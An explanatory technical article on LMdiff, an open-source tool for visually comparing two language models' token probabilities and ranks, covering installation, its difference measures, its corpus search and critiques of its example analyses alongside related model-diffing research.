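# LMdiff, a visual tool for comparing two language models token by token

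## What LMdiff compares and how to set up a comparison

LMdiff is an open-source program for comparing two language models. It gives both models the same text and shows which one better predicted each word or piece of a word. The models are usually closely related, such as one model before and after further training, or a large model and a small one trained to imitate it. Hendrik Strobelt and Benjamin Hoover of IBM Research, Arvind Satyanarayan of MIT and Sebastian Gehrmann of Google Research developed LMdiff and published a paper on it in 2021.

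The more common way to compare models is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which each model earns a score. Because the score is an average, two models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly may fail on different questions, and a model that gains two points after further training may have improved on medical text while getting worse on legal text. The score also can't be traced back to the words that caused the errors. Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues (2021) point out in *LMDIFF* that comparing models by such scores was common practice, while existing tools gave only rudimentary help with comparing two models' outputs on a particular document. Many research questions of the time depended on comparing outputs this way, including how models handle gendered words and how a model changes during further training.

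### Tokens, probabilities and ranks

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model can use. If each word is one token and the full stop is another, the sentence "The baker opened the oven." has six tokens.

At each position the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1: the probability of token *k* is $e^{\beta x_k} / \sum_j e^{\beta x_j}$, where $x_k$ is its logit and $\beta$ a scaling factor, normally 1. Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens. With an invented vocabulary of three, the fifth position of the sentence might look like this for a general model and for the same model after training on recipes:

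| Candidate | Logit, general model | Probability | Logit, recipe model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.24 |
| oven | 2 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.67 |
| window | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

The actual token in the text is "oven". Its probability (the "token probability" from here on) is 0.24 under the general model and 0.67 under the recipe model. Its rank, or position in the vocabulary when sorted from most to least probable, is 2 under the general model and 1 under the recipe model. LMdiff uses both numbers. Strobelt and colleagues include the rank because the probability depends on the scaling factor $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 2, the general model's probability for "oven" would fall to 0.12, but its rank would still be 2. They note that probabilities remain comparable as long as both models use the same factor.

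The text a model uses to predict a token depends on the model's type. An autoregressive model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, uses only the text before the token, so it predicts "opened" from "The baker". A masked model, such as Google's BERT, predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides, so it can also use "the oven".

Most of the pairs that people want to compare come from fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning further trains an existing model, called the base model, on narrower data or a particular task, as with the recipes above. Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger model's outputs. DistilGPT-2, for example, is a distilled version of GPT-2.

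### Origins in the detection of generated text

LMdiff's predecessor, *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), displayed the predictions of a single model to help readers recognise machine-written text. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush assumed that text generators mostly choose words that a model ranks near the top, whereas people choose lower-ranked words more often. GLTR colours each word by its rank under a detection model: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. The deployed version used GPT-2 and BERT. Because BERT needs text on both sides of a word, the program hid each word in turn and supplied 30 words of context in each direction.

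The assumption held for the 300 articles they tested. Human-written texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as generated texts did. The ranks were also more informative than the probabilities. A classifier that used only the share of words in each colour band reached an AUC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation), compared with 0.71 for one that used the average probability.

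Gehrmann and colleagues then gave 35 students 90 seconds to pick out the real texts. Accuracy was 54.2% without the colours and 72.3% with them. All the students did the unaided round first and had a short tutorial before the second, so practice may explain some of the gain.

In LMdiff, the colour of a token shows the difference between two models. The developers demonstrated the tool at the 2020 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, and the abstract for that demonstration, *LMdiff*, already describes the main features: a live demo, a box for the user's own text and an offline search for interesting samples. Its sample question is which parts of a specialised text a fine-tuned model captures better than a general one. According to the project page of Strobelt and colleagues at BigScience, an open research collaboration on language models, LMdiff won the NeurIPS best demo award for 2020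 and was partly developed during BigScience. The paper followed in November 2021 in the demonstrations track of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

### Which models are comparable

LMdiff subtracts one model's number from the other's at each position, which makes sense only if both models have the same token there. Strobelt and colleagues therefore call two models comparable if they use the same tokenization scheme and vocabulary. Both models then encode any phrase identically, including the special marker tokens that some tokenizers add.

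If a second model's tokenizer splits "baker" into "bak" and "er", the third token is "opened" for one model and "er" for the other, and every later position is off by one. Aligning the models by word, as the later method BehaviorBox does, corrects the positions but does not make the ranks comparable. A rank of 40 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens does not mean the same as a rank of 40 in one of 100,000, and a word that one model predicts in two steps has no single rank.

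The version of LMdiff that the developers put online offered nine models, in three compatible groups:

| Type | Models in the group | How they are related |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, English | GPT-2, DistilGPT-2, GPT-2-ArXiv, GPT-2-ArXiv-NLP | The original, a distilled version, and two versions fine-tuned on scientific papers, the last only on papers about language processing |
| Masked, English | BERT-base-uncased, DistilBERT, DistilBERT-SST-2 | The original, a distilled version, and the distilled version fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment |
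| Autoregressive, German | GPT-2-German, GPT-2-German-Faust | A model trained on various German texts, and the same model fine-tuned on Goethe's *Faust* |

The rule permits ten of the 36 possible pairs among the nine models: six in the first group, three in the second and one in the third. GPT-2-German cannot be paired with the English GPT-2 models, even though it shares their design. In this selection, the rule also happens to prevent pairing autoregressive models with masked ones. This is useful because a masked model has context on both sides of a token and would often assign higher probabilities for that reason alone.

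One pair of models in the README for *LMdiff* by Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues (2021) appears to break the rule. The README's example of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version is `distilbert-base-cased` with `distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english`. A cased model keeps capital letters, while an uncased one converts text to lower case before splitting it, so "The" and "the" are different tokens for the first model and the same token for the second. The names also indicate that the fine-tuned model descends from the uncased DistilBERT, not the cased one, so the right partner would be `distilbert-base-uncased`. The README's other two examples, `bert-base-cased` with `distilbert-base-cased` and `gpt2` with `gpt2-large`, fit the rule.

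Checking an unfamiliar pair is safer than trusting the models' names. The check involves loading both tokenizers, comparing their vocabularies, and encoding the same few sentences with each, including capitals, numbers and rare words. The two lists of tokens should match exactly.

### Preparing the data and starting the program

LMdiff runs on Transformers, the Python library of the company Hugging Face, and accepts autoregressive and masked models from Hugging Face's online collection or from a local folder. After downloading the code, the user installs it from its main folder:

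```
conda env create -f environment.yml
conda activate LMdiff
pip install -e .
```

To compare two models over a collection of texts, the user needs a plain text file with one phrase per line and a short header:

```
---
checksum: 7c41e09b
name: kitchen-sentences
type: human_created
---
The baker opened the oven.
The surgeon opened the window.
```

The `checksum` identifies the exact state of the file. Users can calculate it any way they like, but it must change whenever anything below the header changes, including the order of the lines. The `type` is either `human_created` or `machine_generated`. A phrase can be several sentences long, as long as it fits into the model and the available memory. The program loads the whole file into memory, which limits the size of the collection. The script `scripts/make_dataset.py` adds the header to an ordinary list of phrases, and Strobelt and colleagues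 also supply functions that build the file from a Python list or a Hugging Face dataset.

The next command runs both models over every phrase and stores the results, so that later comparisons need not repeat the work:

```
python scripts/preprocess.py all gpt2 distilgpt2 kitchen.txt --output-dir results
```

The word `all` stays as it is. After it come the two models, the data file and the folder for the output. A second command starts the server, and the user opens the interface in a browser:

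```
python backend/server/main.py --config results
```

The interface expects GPT-style tokens by default. For models with BERT's tokenization the user adds `-t bert`, so that the text displays properly.

Someone who wants to try out a few sentences can skip the data file and the preprocessing:

```
python backend/server/main.py --m1 gpt2 --m2 distilgpt2
```

In this mode, the user types or pastes a text and LMdiff compares the models on it directly, without searching a larger collection. This is also a quick way to check whether both models load before processing a corpus, which can take hours.

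### The state of the software

The last recorded change to the code was on 28 December 2023. The README links to an online demo, but it is unconfirmed whether the demo still runs, so new users should plan to install LMdiff locally. They cannot download the online version's ready-made data, because that requires a private configuration file that only the developers have.

The most likely obstacle is LMdiff's dependence on the Transformers library. Strobelt and colleagues require that a model load through the Transformers class `AutoModelWithLMHead`. A user in the forum thread *About the origin of the model category names in `AutoModelWithLMHead`* quotes a warning Hugging Face later added, which says that the class is deprecated and will be removed in a future version. The replacements are `AutoModelForCausalLM` for autoregressive models and `AutoModelForMaskedLM` for masked ones. The version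 5 documentation page *Auto Classes* lists both replacements but not the old class. The *Transformers v5 release notes*, from January 2026, announce the removal of many long-deprecated features without naming this one. The class has therefore probably been removed, though its absence from the documentation does not prove it. Version 5 is now well established, and Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0 at the end of October 2026.

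There are two plausible workarounds. The user can install a version 4 release of Transformers, which rules out newer models that only version 5 supports, or replace the old function in LMdiff's code with the one that fits the model's type. The second option may reveal other incompatibilities, and one change in version 5 could distort a comparison without causing an error. Transformers used to load models in 32-bit precision by default, but now it keeps the precision they were saved in. If one model was saved in 16 bits and the other in 32, some small differences in probability could come from rounding. Loading both models at the same precision avoids this problem.

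### Models with different tokenizers

None of this helps with two models from different companies, which rarely share a tokenizer. They can still be compared on whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and its log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_0, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of text $x$, and $y_0$ marks its beginning. The sum covers the same sentence whether "baker" contributes one term or two.

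Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, applied this to 1,018 autoregressive models. They drew 10,000 passages, on average 972 bytes long, from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and computed every model's log-likelihood for each one. This gives a list of 10,000 numbers for each model, and models with similar lists lie close together on a map. The distance between two models is also related to their Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of model *i* from model *j* is the average of $\ell_i(x) - \ell_j(x)$ over texts that model *i* generates. If both models closely approximate the process that produced the passages, twice this divergence is roughly the variance of $\ell_i(x) - \ell_j(x)$ across the passages. Estimating the divergence this way requires no generated text, and each model needs only one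 run over the passages, however many others it is later compared with.

Tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, so an average per token would not be comparable between models. Oyama and colleagues therefore divide by the text's length in bytes. On this scale, Meta's Llama-3-8B is 0.21 bits per byte away from a version fine-tuned for medicine. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model is 0.36 from its chat version and 1.36 from Mistral-7B-Instruct, another company's model. The choice of passages matters because a model whose training data included the Pile is likely to score better on these passages than its general ability warrants.

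The sum doesn't show where in a sentence two models differ. Suppose one model gives "baker" a probability of 0.02 and "oven" 0.30, a second gives them 0.01 and 0.60, and the two agree on every other token. Both products are 0.006, so the sentence has the same log-likelihood under both models, even though they disagree by a factor of two on each noun. LMdiff would show one noun in each model's colour. Oyama and colleagues also describe an extension that uses the sequence of conditional probabilities instead of the sum. That would restore the positions, but it would also bring back the alignment problem for models that split "baker" differently.

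## Reading two models' differences on one text

LMdiff runs both models over the same sequence of tokens. At each position, the models receive the actual text up to that point, even if they would have continued it differently, and LMdiff records the probability and rank each gives to the next token in the text. The instance view, which shows one text at a time, displays these numbers and the differences between them.

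### The three differences

Let $x_i$ be the token at position $i$, and $r_1(i)$ and $r_2(i)$ its ranks under the first and second model. The user can choose between the difference in probability, the difference in rank and the difference in clamped rank, which counts every rank above 50 as 50:

$$d_{\text{prob}}(i) = p_1(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}) - p_2(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

$$d_{\text{rank}}(i) = r_1(i) - r_2(i)$$

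$$d_{\text{clamped}}(i) = \min(r_1(i), 50) - \min(r_2(i), 50)$$

With masked models, the probabilities also depend on the text after the token.

In the sentence about the baker, the general model gave "oven" a probability of 0.245 and the recipe model gave it 0.665. Subtracting the recipe model's values from the general model's gives a probability difference of −0.420 and 2 − 1 = 1 for both rank differences. All three differences show that the recipe model predicted "oven" better. Their signs differ because a better-predicted token has a higher probability but a lower rank number.

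### The instance view

LMdiff avoids this confusion over signs by using the same colour scheme for every measure. A token is red if the first model predicted it better, blue if the second did, and white if there is little or no difference.

The colour does not show how hard a token was to predict. For example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 produce the same shade as 0.15 and 0.05. Step plots show each model's probabilities and ranks along the text. Pointing at a token highlights it in both the text and the plots. The user can also colour the text by one model's values alone, in shades of grey.

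A histogram shows how the differences are distributed over the text. If its centre is clearly to one side, Strobelt and colleagues take this as a sign that one model is better at reproducing the text. This can be wrong when the histogram shows differences in probability. Suppose the first model gives "baker" 0.03 and "oven" 0.30, the second gives them 0.01 and 0.60, and the two agree on every other token. The differences are +0.02 and −0.30, so the histogram favours the second model. But the first model gives the whole sentence a probability 1.5 times as high, since 0.03 × 0.30 is 0.009 and 0.01 × 0.60 is 0.006.

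Selecting a token opens a detail view with all its difference measures and each model's most probable predictions for that position. In the developers' screenshot, "that" ranks first in one model's predictions and second in the other's. Clicking a token keeps its details on the page, so the user can examine several positions together. Within the instance view, only the detail view shows words that are not in the text. These words often explain a strong colour, since the other model may have predicted a synonym or something unrelated.

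### Why LMdiff includes ranks

Ranks, unlike probabilities, do not depend on the scaling factor. This is useful even though LMdiff applies the same factor to both models, because one model's logits can be further apart than the other's. Suppose the first model gives three tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the second gives them 4, 2 and 0. The first model's probabilities are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the second's are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The probabilities differ by about −0.20, +0.13 and +0.07, while every rank difference is zero. A token with a strong colour for probability and none for rank therefore suggests that the models differ in confidence more than in preference.

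### What clamping does to ranks

Strobelt and colleagues clamp ranks because differences near the top of the list matter more. Their example is that a gap between ranks 1 and 5 is more important than one between 44 and 60. That is reasonable, since a model often chooses its first few candidates and rarely its fiftieth. But clamping does not put their own two gaps in the right order:

| Ranks under the two models | Difference | Clamped difference | Difference in natural logarithm |
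|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 4 | 4 | 1.61 |
| 44 and 60 | 16 | 6 | 0.31 |
| 60 and 6,000 | 5,940 | 0 | 4.61 |

Clamping ranks at 50 shrinks the less important gap from 16 to 6, which is still larger than the more important gap of 4. The clamped gap would fall below 4 only if it started at rank 47 or beyond. Clamping also erases every difference between two ranks above 50, however large. But it works well for limiting the effect of extreme values. No token can contribute more than 49, so a single rank of 30,000 can't dominate an average over the text.

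Taking the logarithm of the rank orders the developers' two gaps as intended and keeps the third visible. This was already possible when they built LMdiff. *Detecting Subtle Differences between Human and Model Languages* (2024) traces LogRank, a measure for detecting generated text, to work from 2019. LMdiff does not offer the logarithm, so users who care about rare words should also look at the unclamped difference.

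### Rare tokens and the rest of the vocabulary

The probability difference also works poorly for rare words. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.8, the difference is 0.1 and the ratio is 1.125. If they give another token 0.001 and 0.0001, the difference is only 0.0009, but the ratio is 10. LMdiff colours the first token and leaves the second practically white, even though the models' log-likelihoods differ almost twenty times as much on the second.

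Which token matters more depends on the purpose. Neither model will generate the second token often, so someone interested in typical output can ignore it. But a tenfold increase may be the main finding for someone who wants to know whether a model has learned the names of drugs or villages. The clamped rank is unlikely to show this increase, because tokens this improbable often rank below 50 in both models.

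All three differences also depend only on the token that happens to be in the text. Two models can agree on that token and disagree about the alternatives:

| Candidate | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| oven (in the text) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| door | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| window | 0.10 | 0.60 |

"Oven" has the same probability and the same rank, 2, in both columns, so it stays white under every measure. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, applied to a single position, compares all the candidates:

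$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \parallel p_2) = \sum_{v} p_1(v) \log \frac{p_1(v)}{p_2(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the result is 0.90. Strobelt and colleagues left this measure out of the final interface because they found its numbers too hard to interpret. A value of 0.90 has no obvious meaning, the scale has no upper limit, and swapping the two models generally changes the result. The related Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit and stays the same when the models are swapped, which is partly why Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team chose it in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). For the table above, it is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. In LMdiff, the user would find this disagreement only by selecting "oven" and reading the two lists of predictions, and would have no reason to select it because the token is white.

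### Which model wrote the text?

One of the developers' examples uses LMdiff to identify which model generated a text. They build on GLTR's assumption that text generators mostly produce tokens they rank highly, and infer that a text should be consistently more likely under the model that generated it than under similar models. On a passage generated by GPT-2, that model gave almost every token a probability equal to or higher than DistilGPT-2 did. The developers call this anecdotal evidence and acknowledge that LMdiff cannot test the idea at scale.

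The example shows that GPT-2 predicts this passage better than DistilGPT-2 does. GPT-2 may have written it, but GPT-2 is also the larger model and may predict most English better, including English written by people. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) found such an effect in Facebook's OPT models, where the version with 6.7 billion parameters gave human-written text a higher likelihood than the version with 125 million. They also found that models tend to give high likelihoods to text from models of their own size or larger, and lower ones to text from smaller models. Size therefore affects the comparison even when neither model wrote the text.

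The LMdiff example would be much stronger with two more passages, one written by a person and one generated by DistilGPT-2. If authorship explains GPT-2's advantage, that advantage should be smaller on the human passage and smaller or reversed on DistilGPT-2's.

It is also doubtful that the GPT-2 in the comparison generated the passage. The generated texts supplied with LMdiff come from the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, but `gpt2` on Hugging Face is the smallest version, with 124 million. If the developers loaded the smallest version, the example shows at most that a text generated by a larger GPT-2 is more likely under a smaller GPT-2 than under a distilled copy of that smaller model.

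OpenAI generated these texts by sampling each token from the model's 40 most probable tokens. The model that generated a text should therefore rank every token in its top 40, provided the passage includes the beginning of the text and the tokenizer splits it as it was split during generation. A single token at rank 200 in the step plot would be strong evidence against a candidate model.

A proper test must also account for how predictable a model's own text normally is. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) compare a text's log-perplexity, the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens, with the value expected if a particular model had written the text. For text from that model, the two numbers converge as the text gets longer. Radvand and colleagues prove that the risks of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the model fall exponentially with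 length.

This expected value matters because a text can be too predictable to be typical of a model's output. Suppose a model always chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The expected log-perplexity of its own text is 0.83. A long text consisting only of the first token has a log-perplexity of 0.41, so it is more probable under the model than the model's usual output, but the model would almost never generate it. LMdiff would colour this text strongly in the model's favour if the other model gave the first token a lower probability.

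Attribution without this kind of reference value can fail badly. *The "code" of Ethics* (2023) tested whether the likelihood a model assigns to a piece of code shows that the model wrote it, using five code-generating models. With the threshold set to wrongly accept 5% of the other models' code, the method recognised only about 20% of a model's own code in most cases. For the model CodeGen, the rate was 72.1% on Java and 6.3% on JavaScript. Choosing among known candidates is easier than judging one model in isolation, and a classifier trained to do this was right between 87.2% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the programming language. Comparing two candidates in LMdiff resembles this easier task, but the reader judges by eye, whereas the classifier had hundreds of labelled examples.

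### "Him" and "her" after distillation

The other example concerns coreference, meaning which person or thing a pronoun refers to. WinoBias contains 3,160 sentences for studying gender bias in this task. Strobelt and colleagues added a phrase of the form "[pronoun] refers to the [profession]" to each sentence, so that a model's prediction for the profession indicates which person the model links to the pronoun. An invented example is "The clerk phoned the tailor and thanked him. Him refers to the tailor."

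On one such text, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 ranked "him" and "her" in opposite orders. GPT-2 also gave "Tailor" as the most probable ending of the added phrase, while DistilGPT-2 failed to complete it correctly. The developers conclude that DistilGPT-2 did not strongly associate the pronoun with the profession, and suggest looking for other cases where distillation changes the order of predictions.

The example supports that suggestion but is weak evidence about bias. Two pronouns can swap ranks when their probabilities change only from 0.051 and 0.049 to 0.049 and 0.051, which would hardly affect what the model writes. The detail view shows whether the change was larger. The failed ending is also ambiguous, because DistilGPT-2 may have connected the pronoun with the wrong person or may be worse at reusing words from earlier in a text. Changing only "him" to "her" throughout would help separate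 these explanations. If DistilGPT-2 misses "Tailor" with both pronouns, gender is probably not the cause. Supporting a claim about bias would require the same swap in many sentences, with some professions that people associate with men and others that they associate with women.

*Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) describes a tool that makes such substitutions systematically. It swaps words in a prompt, has a model continue each version, and stores the continuations with their token probabilities and the substituted word. The tool also accounts for words that consist of several tokens, which affect any comparison of professions. If "bak" has a probability of 0.1 and "ery" then has 0.9, the probability of "bakery" is their product, 0.09. The tool instead shows their geometric mean, 0.3. This keeps long words from looking improbable merely because of their length, but it is not the word's probability.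 LMdiff leaves the tokens separate, so a user comparing "tailor" with a longer profession name has to decide how to combine the token probabilities.

### What the models would write themselves

LMdiff scores an existing text. The detail view lists each model's candidates for one position, but both models then predict the next position from the given text, so the user never sees what either would write on its own. The models could choose different words even at a nearly white token. Suppose one model gives "door" a probability of 0.51 and "oven" 0.49, while the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51. If both always choose the most probable token, they write different words here, and the rest of their texts may differ too.

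One way to find out is to let both models continue from the places where they disagree most. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried this on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They fed responses written by one version into both and calculated the KL divergence at each position from the 20 most probable tokens. They divided this by the sum of the two models' entropies, which measure how widely each model spreads its probability. This favours positions where the models are confident but disagree over those where both are unsure. At each of the highest-scoring positions, they sampled 20 short continuations from each version.

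The method found real differences between the two versions, but mostly in formatting. At one position in an answer about anniversary messages, all 20 continuations from the newer version used Markdown headings and all 20 from the older one used bold text. Kempf and colleagues suspect that token-level methods inherently struggle to reveal more abstract differences. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, especially since their other methods also found many formatting differences.

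Other tools compare models by their responses. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a program in which a third language model rates pairs of responses to the same prompt and explains its ratings. The user can see which kinds of prompts each model does better on, which reasons the third model gives most often, and which phrases one model uses more than the other. LLM Comparator needs neither token probabilities nor a shared tokenizer, so it can compare models that LMdiff can't.

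Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use the program on their own evaluations. One noticed that a model answered a coding question with code alone while the other added explanations, then found more such cases by filtering for coding prompts. The study shows that experienced users could form and check ideas with the tool, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show that they did better than they would have with a spreadsheet. The results also depend on the judge that rated the responses, and some participants read individual responses to check whether its ratings made sense.

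LLMbench, a browser program by David M. Berry of the University of Sussex, shows two models' responses to a prompt along with their token probabilities. Berry (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o about an essay by the Italian writer Italo Calvino. At position 26, Gemini chose "concerning" with a probability of 11.76%, and GPT-4o chose "and" with 49.27%. The models were predicting from different contexts, since Gemini was describing the essay's themes while GPT-4o was still explaining that Calvino had given it as a lecture in Turin in 1967. Once two responses diverge, the difference between their probabilities reflects both the models and the text each has written so far. LLMbench counted 281 positions with different tokens, and the shorter response had only 287 tokens. Berry warns that the models' tokenizers also differ, so even the position numbers do not refer to the same units.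 LMdiff avoids both problems by giving both models the same text and comparing only models that share a tokenizer.

A single response is also only one of many that a model could have written. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, therefore built GROVE, which samples many responses and merges their shared words into a graph. Each response is a path through the graph, and paths separate where the wording differs. In three online studies, participants used both the graph and a plain list of the responses:

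| Task | Participants | Included in the paired analysis | More accurate display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets of responses is more varied | 47 | 36 | Graph, by 12 percentage points |
| Answer questions about 20 responses to one prompt | 44 | 26 | List, by 5.7 points |
| Find differences between responses to two prompts | 40 | 40 | List, by 10 points |

The first two analyses exclude people who did not complete both conditions, some of whom ran out of time. The second study excluded 18 of 44 people, enough to make its fairly small difference uncertain. The third excluded nobody, and its task is the closest to LMdiff's, though it compared prompts rather than models. People found specific differences more accurately by reading the texts than by using a visual summary.

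Strobelt and colleagues report no user study of LMdiff, and the students who tested GLTR saw colours from only one model. LMdiff keeps the text readable, so it may avoid some of the graph's difficulties. It is still unclear whether its red and blue tokens help people reach correct conclusions about two models.

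## Finding the texts on which two models differ most

LMdiff's global view searches a whole corpus and suggests the texts on which two models differ most. This is useful because a user who chooses texts by hand will mostly look where they already expect a difference. The user can then open any of the suggested texts in the instance view.

### How the search works

The preprocessing command does the slow part of the search before the user opens the interface. The full sequence is:

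1. Each model reads every text in the corpus. For each token, LMdiff records the probability, the rank and the model's ten most probable predictions.
2. LMdiff saves these values in a cache, with a separate file for each model and corpus.
3. It checks that two caches cover the same corpus and come from comparable models.
4. It compares the stored values token by token and combines the differences into scores for each text.
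5. It lists the 50 highest-scoring texts for each measure.

The interface also shows a histogram of the scores across the corpus, with short black lines marking the outliers. This lets the user see how far the suggested texts are from ordinary ones.

Each cache describes only one model, so it can be reused in every comparison that includes that model. The four English GPT-2 models in the online version form six pairs but need only four runs over a corpus. Strobelt and colleagues report that comparing two existing caches takes seconds. The saving grows quickly with the number of models. The 1,018 models in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, for example, form 517,653 pairs.

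A user could also use the cache to calculate some measures that LMdiff lacks, such as differences in log-probability or log-rank, without running the models again. The exact KL divergence would require a new run because it depends on the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. Any change to the corpus, even removing a single line, also requires new caches.

### Four measures, averaged or at their maximum

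Three of the corpus measures are the differences in probability, rank and clamped rank from the instance view. The fourth counts how many tokens in one model's top-10 predictions are missing from the other's, so it is three when the two lists share seven tokens.

This count does not depend on which token appears in the text, so it can reveal disagreements about the alternatives that the other measures miss. But it ignores the order and probabilities of the tokens in each list. If one model ranks "door" above "window" and the other does the reverse, the count does not reflect the difference as long as both words are in both lists.

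For each measure, the user can rank texts by the average over their tokens or by the largest value at any one token. The choice can reverse the order of two texts, as in this invented example with 40 tokens each:

| Clamped rank differences in the text | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 47 at one token, 0 at the other 39 | 1.175 | 47 |
| 2 at every token | 2 | 2 |

Ranking by the average difference puts the second text at the top, so it is more useful for finding a style or subject that one model handles better throughout. Ranking by the maximum difference puts the first text at the top, so it is more useful for finding a name or fact that only one model predicts.

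Both the average and the maximum difference depend on the length of the text. Short texts reach extreme averages more easily, since a single difference of 47 raises the average of a 10-token text by 4.7, four times its effect in a 40-token text. Long texts are more likely to contain a token with an extreme difference. If 1% of tokens have a difference above 40, scattered at random, about 10% of 10-token texts contain one, compared with 63% of 100-token texts. Cutting the corpus into pieces of similar length reduces both effects.

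Strobelt and colleagues do not specify whether LMdiff keeps the signs of the differences when it averages them. If it does, a text with differences of +20 and −20 would average zero and not appear in the list. A user can check this with a small corpus that includes such a text.

### What distillation did to commonsense answers

CommonsenseQA contains 12,102 questions, each with one correct answer and four wrong ones. Strobelt and colleagues joined each question to its correct answer and compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2 on the resulting texts. They found that GPT-2 did much better overall, commonly ranking the correct answer 1 to 5 places higher. In one outlier, GPT-2 ranked the correct answer 3rd and DistilGPT-2 ranked it 466th, a difference of 463 places, or 47 after clamping. Strobelt and colleagues ask why distillation suppressed this piece of knowledge and whether the suppressed answers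 have something in common.

The outlier is a good starting point for that question, but the overall result is less clear. The histogram shows the average clamped rank difference for each text, and the texts include the questions, so GPT-2 could get a better average partly by predicting the wording of the questions. The comparison also leaves out the wrong answers. If GPT-2 ranks all five answers higher than DistilGPT-2 does, it may be better at recognising what kind of word should follow without being better at choosing the correct one.

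A more direct test would score only the answers, including the wrong ones. It could also adjust for how common each answer is, using a method from *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026). The method subtracts the log-likelihood of a response on its own from its log-likelihood after the prompt:

$$\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer})$$

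If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.02 both with and without the question, the result is zero, because the question has not made the answer any more likely.

### When the top results are bad data

The global view's search can also find faulty texts. Strobelt and colleagues searched BioLang, a corpus of 12 million abstracts and captions from the life sciences, for differences between GPT-2 and GPT-2-ArXiv. The top-ranked texts all had severe encoding errors. They contained repetitive, meaningless sequences of characters, which GPT-2 predicted much better than the fine-tuned model did. The developers recommend removing such texts from the corpus.

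The models do differ on these texts, but the user learns little from the difference about how they handle biology. To check whether damage explains a high score, the user can look in the original file for garbled characters, leftover markup or repeated strings. The instance view then shows whether the strong colours fall on the damaged part or on readable words.

Colour alone can mislead, though, because damaged text can also affect the models' predictions for the words after it. A safer test is to repair the text and run both models again. If the difference disappears, the damage caused it. Otherwise, the difference deserves a closer look. Damaged texts may also have pushed more informative ones out of the top 50, so the user should remove them from the corpus and repeat the search.

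LMdiff's search can find a difference between two models only if some text in the corpus brings it out, so even a search of clean data can miss differences. Kempf and colleagues ran into the same limitation when they compared Google's Gemma 2 with a version fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Their two main methods, which compare models' responses, both missed this assumption when they used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. A language model judged only 57 of those prompts likely to reveal it. The fine-tuned model did show the assumption on other prompts, such as "What should I wear to a wedding?"

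### Why the top 50 do not show the typical difference

The top 50 will look striking in almost any large corpus, and a larger corpus will produce a more extreme list even when the models are the same. Suppose two models are equally good on average and the scores of individual texts follow a normal distribution around zero. The 50 scores most favourable to the first model would begin about 2.6 standard deviations above zero in a corpus of 12,102 texts, and about 4.5 standard deviations above zero in a corpus of 12 million.

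Choosing the best-performing candidate biases its observed performance upwards, which statisticians call the winner's curse (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*). A related problem occurs in LMdiff when the user generalises from a selected text. If a question about flags tops the list, other questions about flags will probably show a smaller difference, because part of the high score came from that question's particular wording. The score is still correct for the selected text, and running the models again should give practically the same number.

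One correction for this bias, by Zrnic and Fithian, also covers the top several candidates. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer another in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*. These methods need an estimate of the uncertainty in each candidate's score, which LMdiff's single number per text does not provide. A user could get this estimate by grouping the texts by subject beforehand and comparing the subjects' averages. To find only the typical difference, it is simpler to use every text in the corpus or a random sample.

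Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between two models on each question and reporting the average with its standard error. For $n$ independent texts with differences $d_1$ to $d_n$, these are:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

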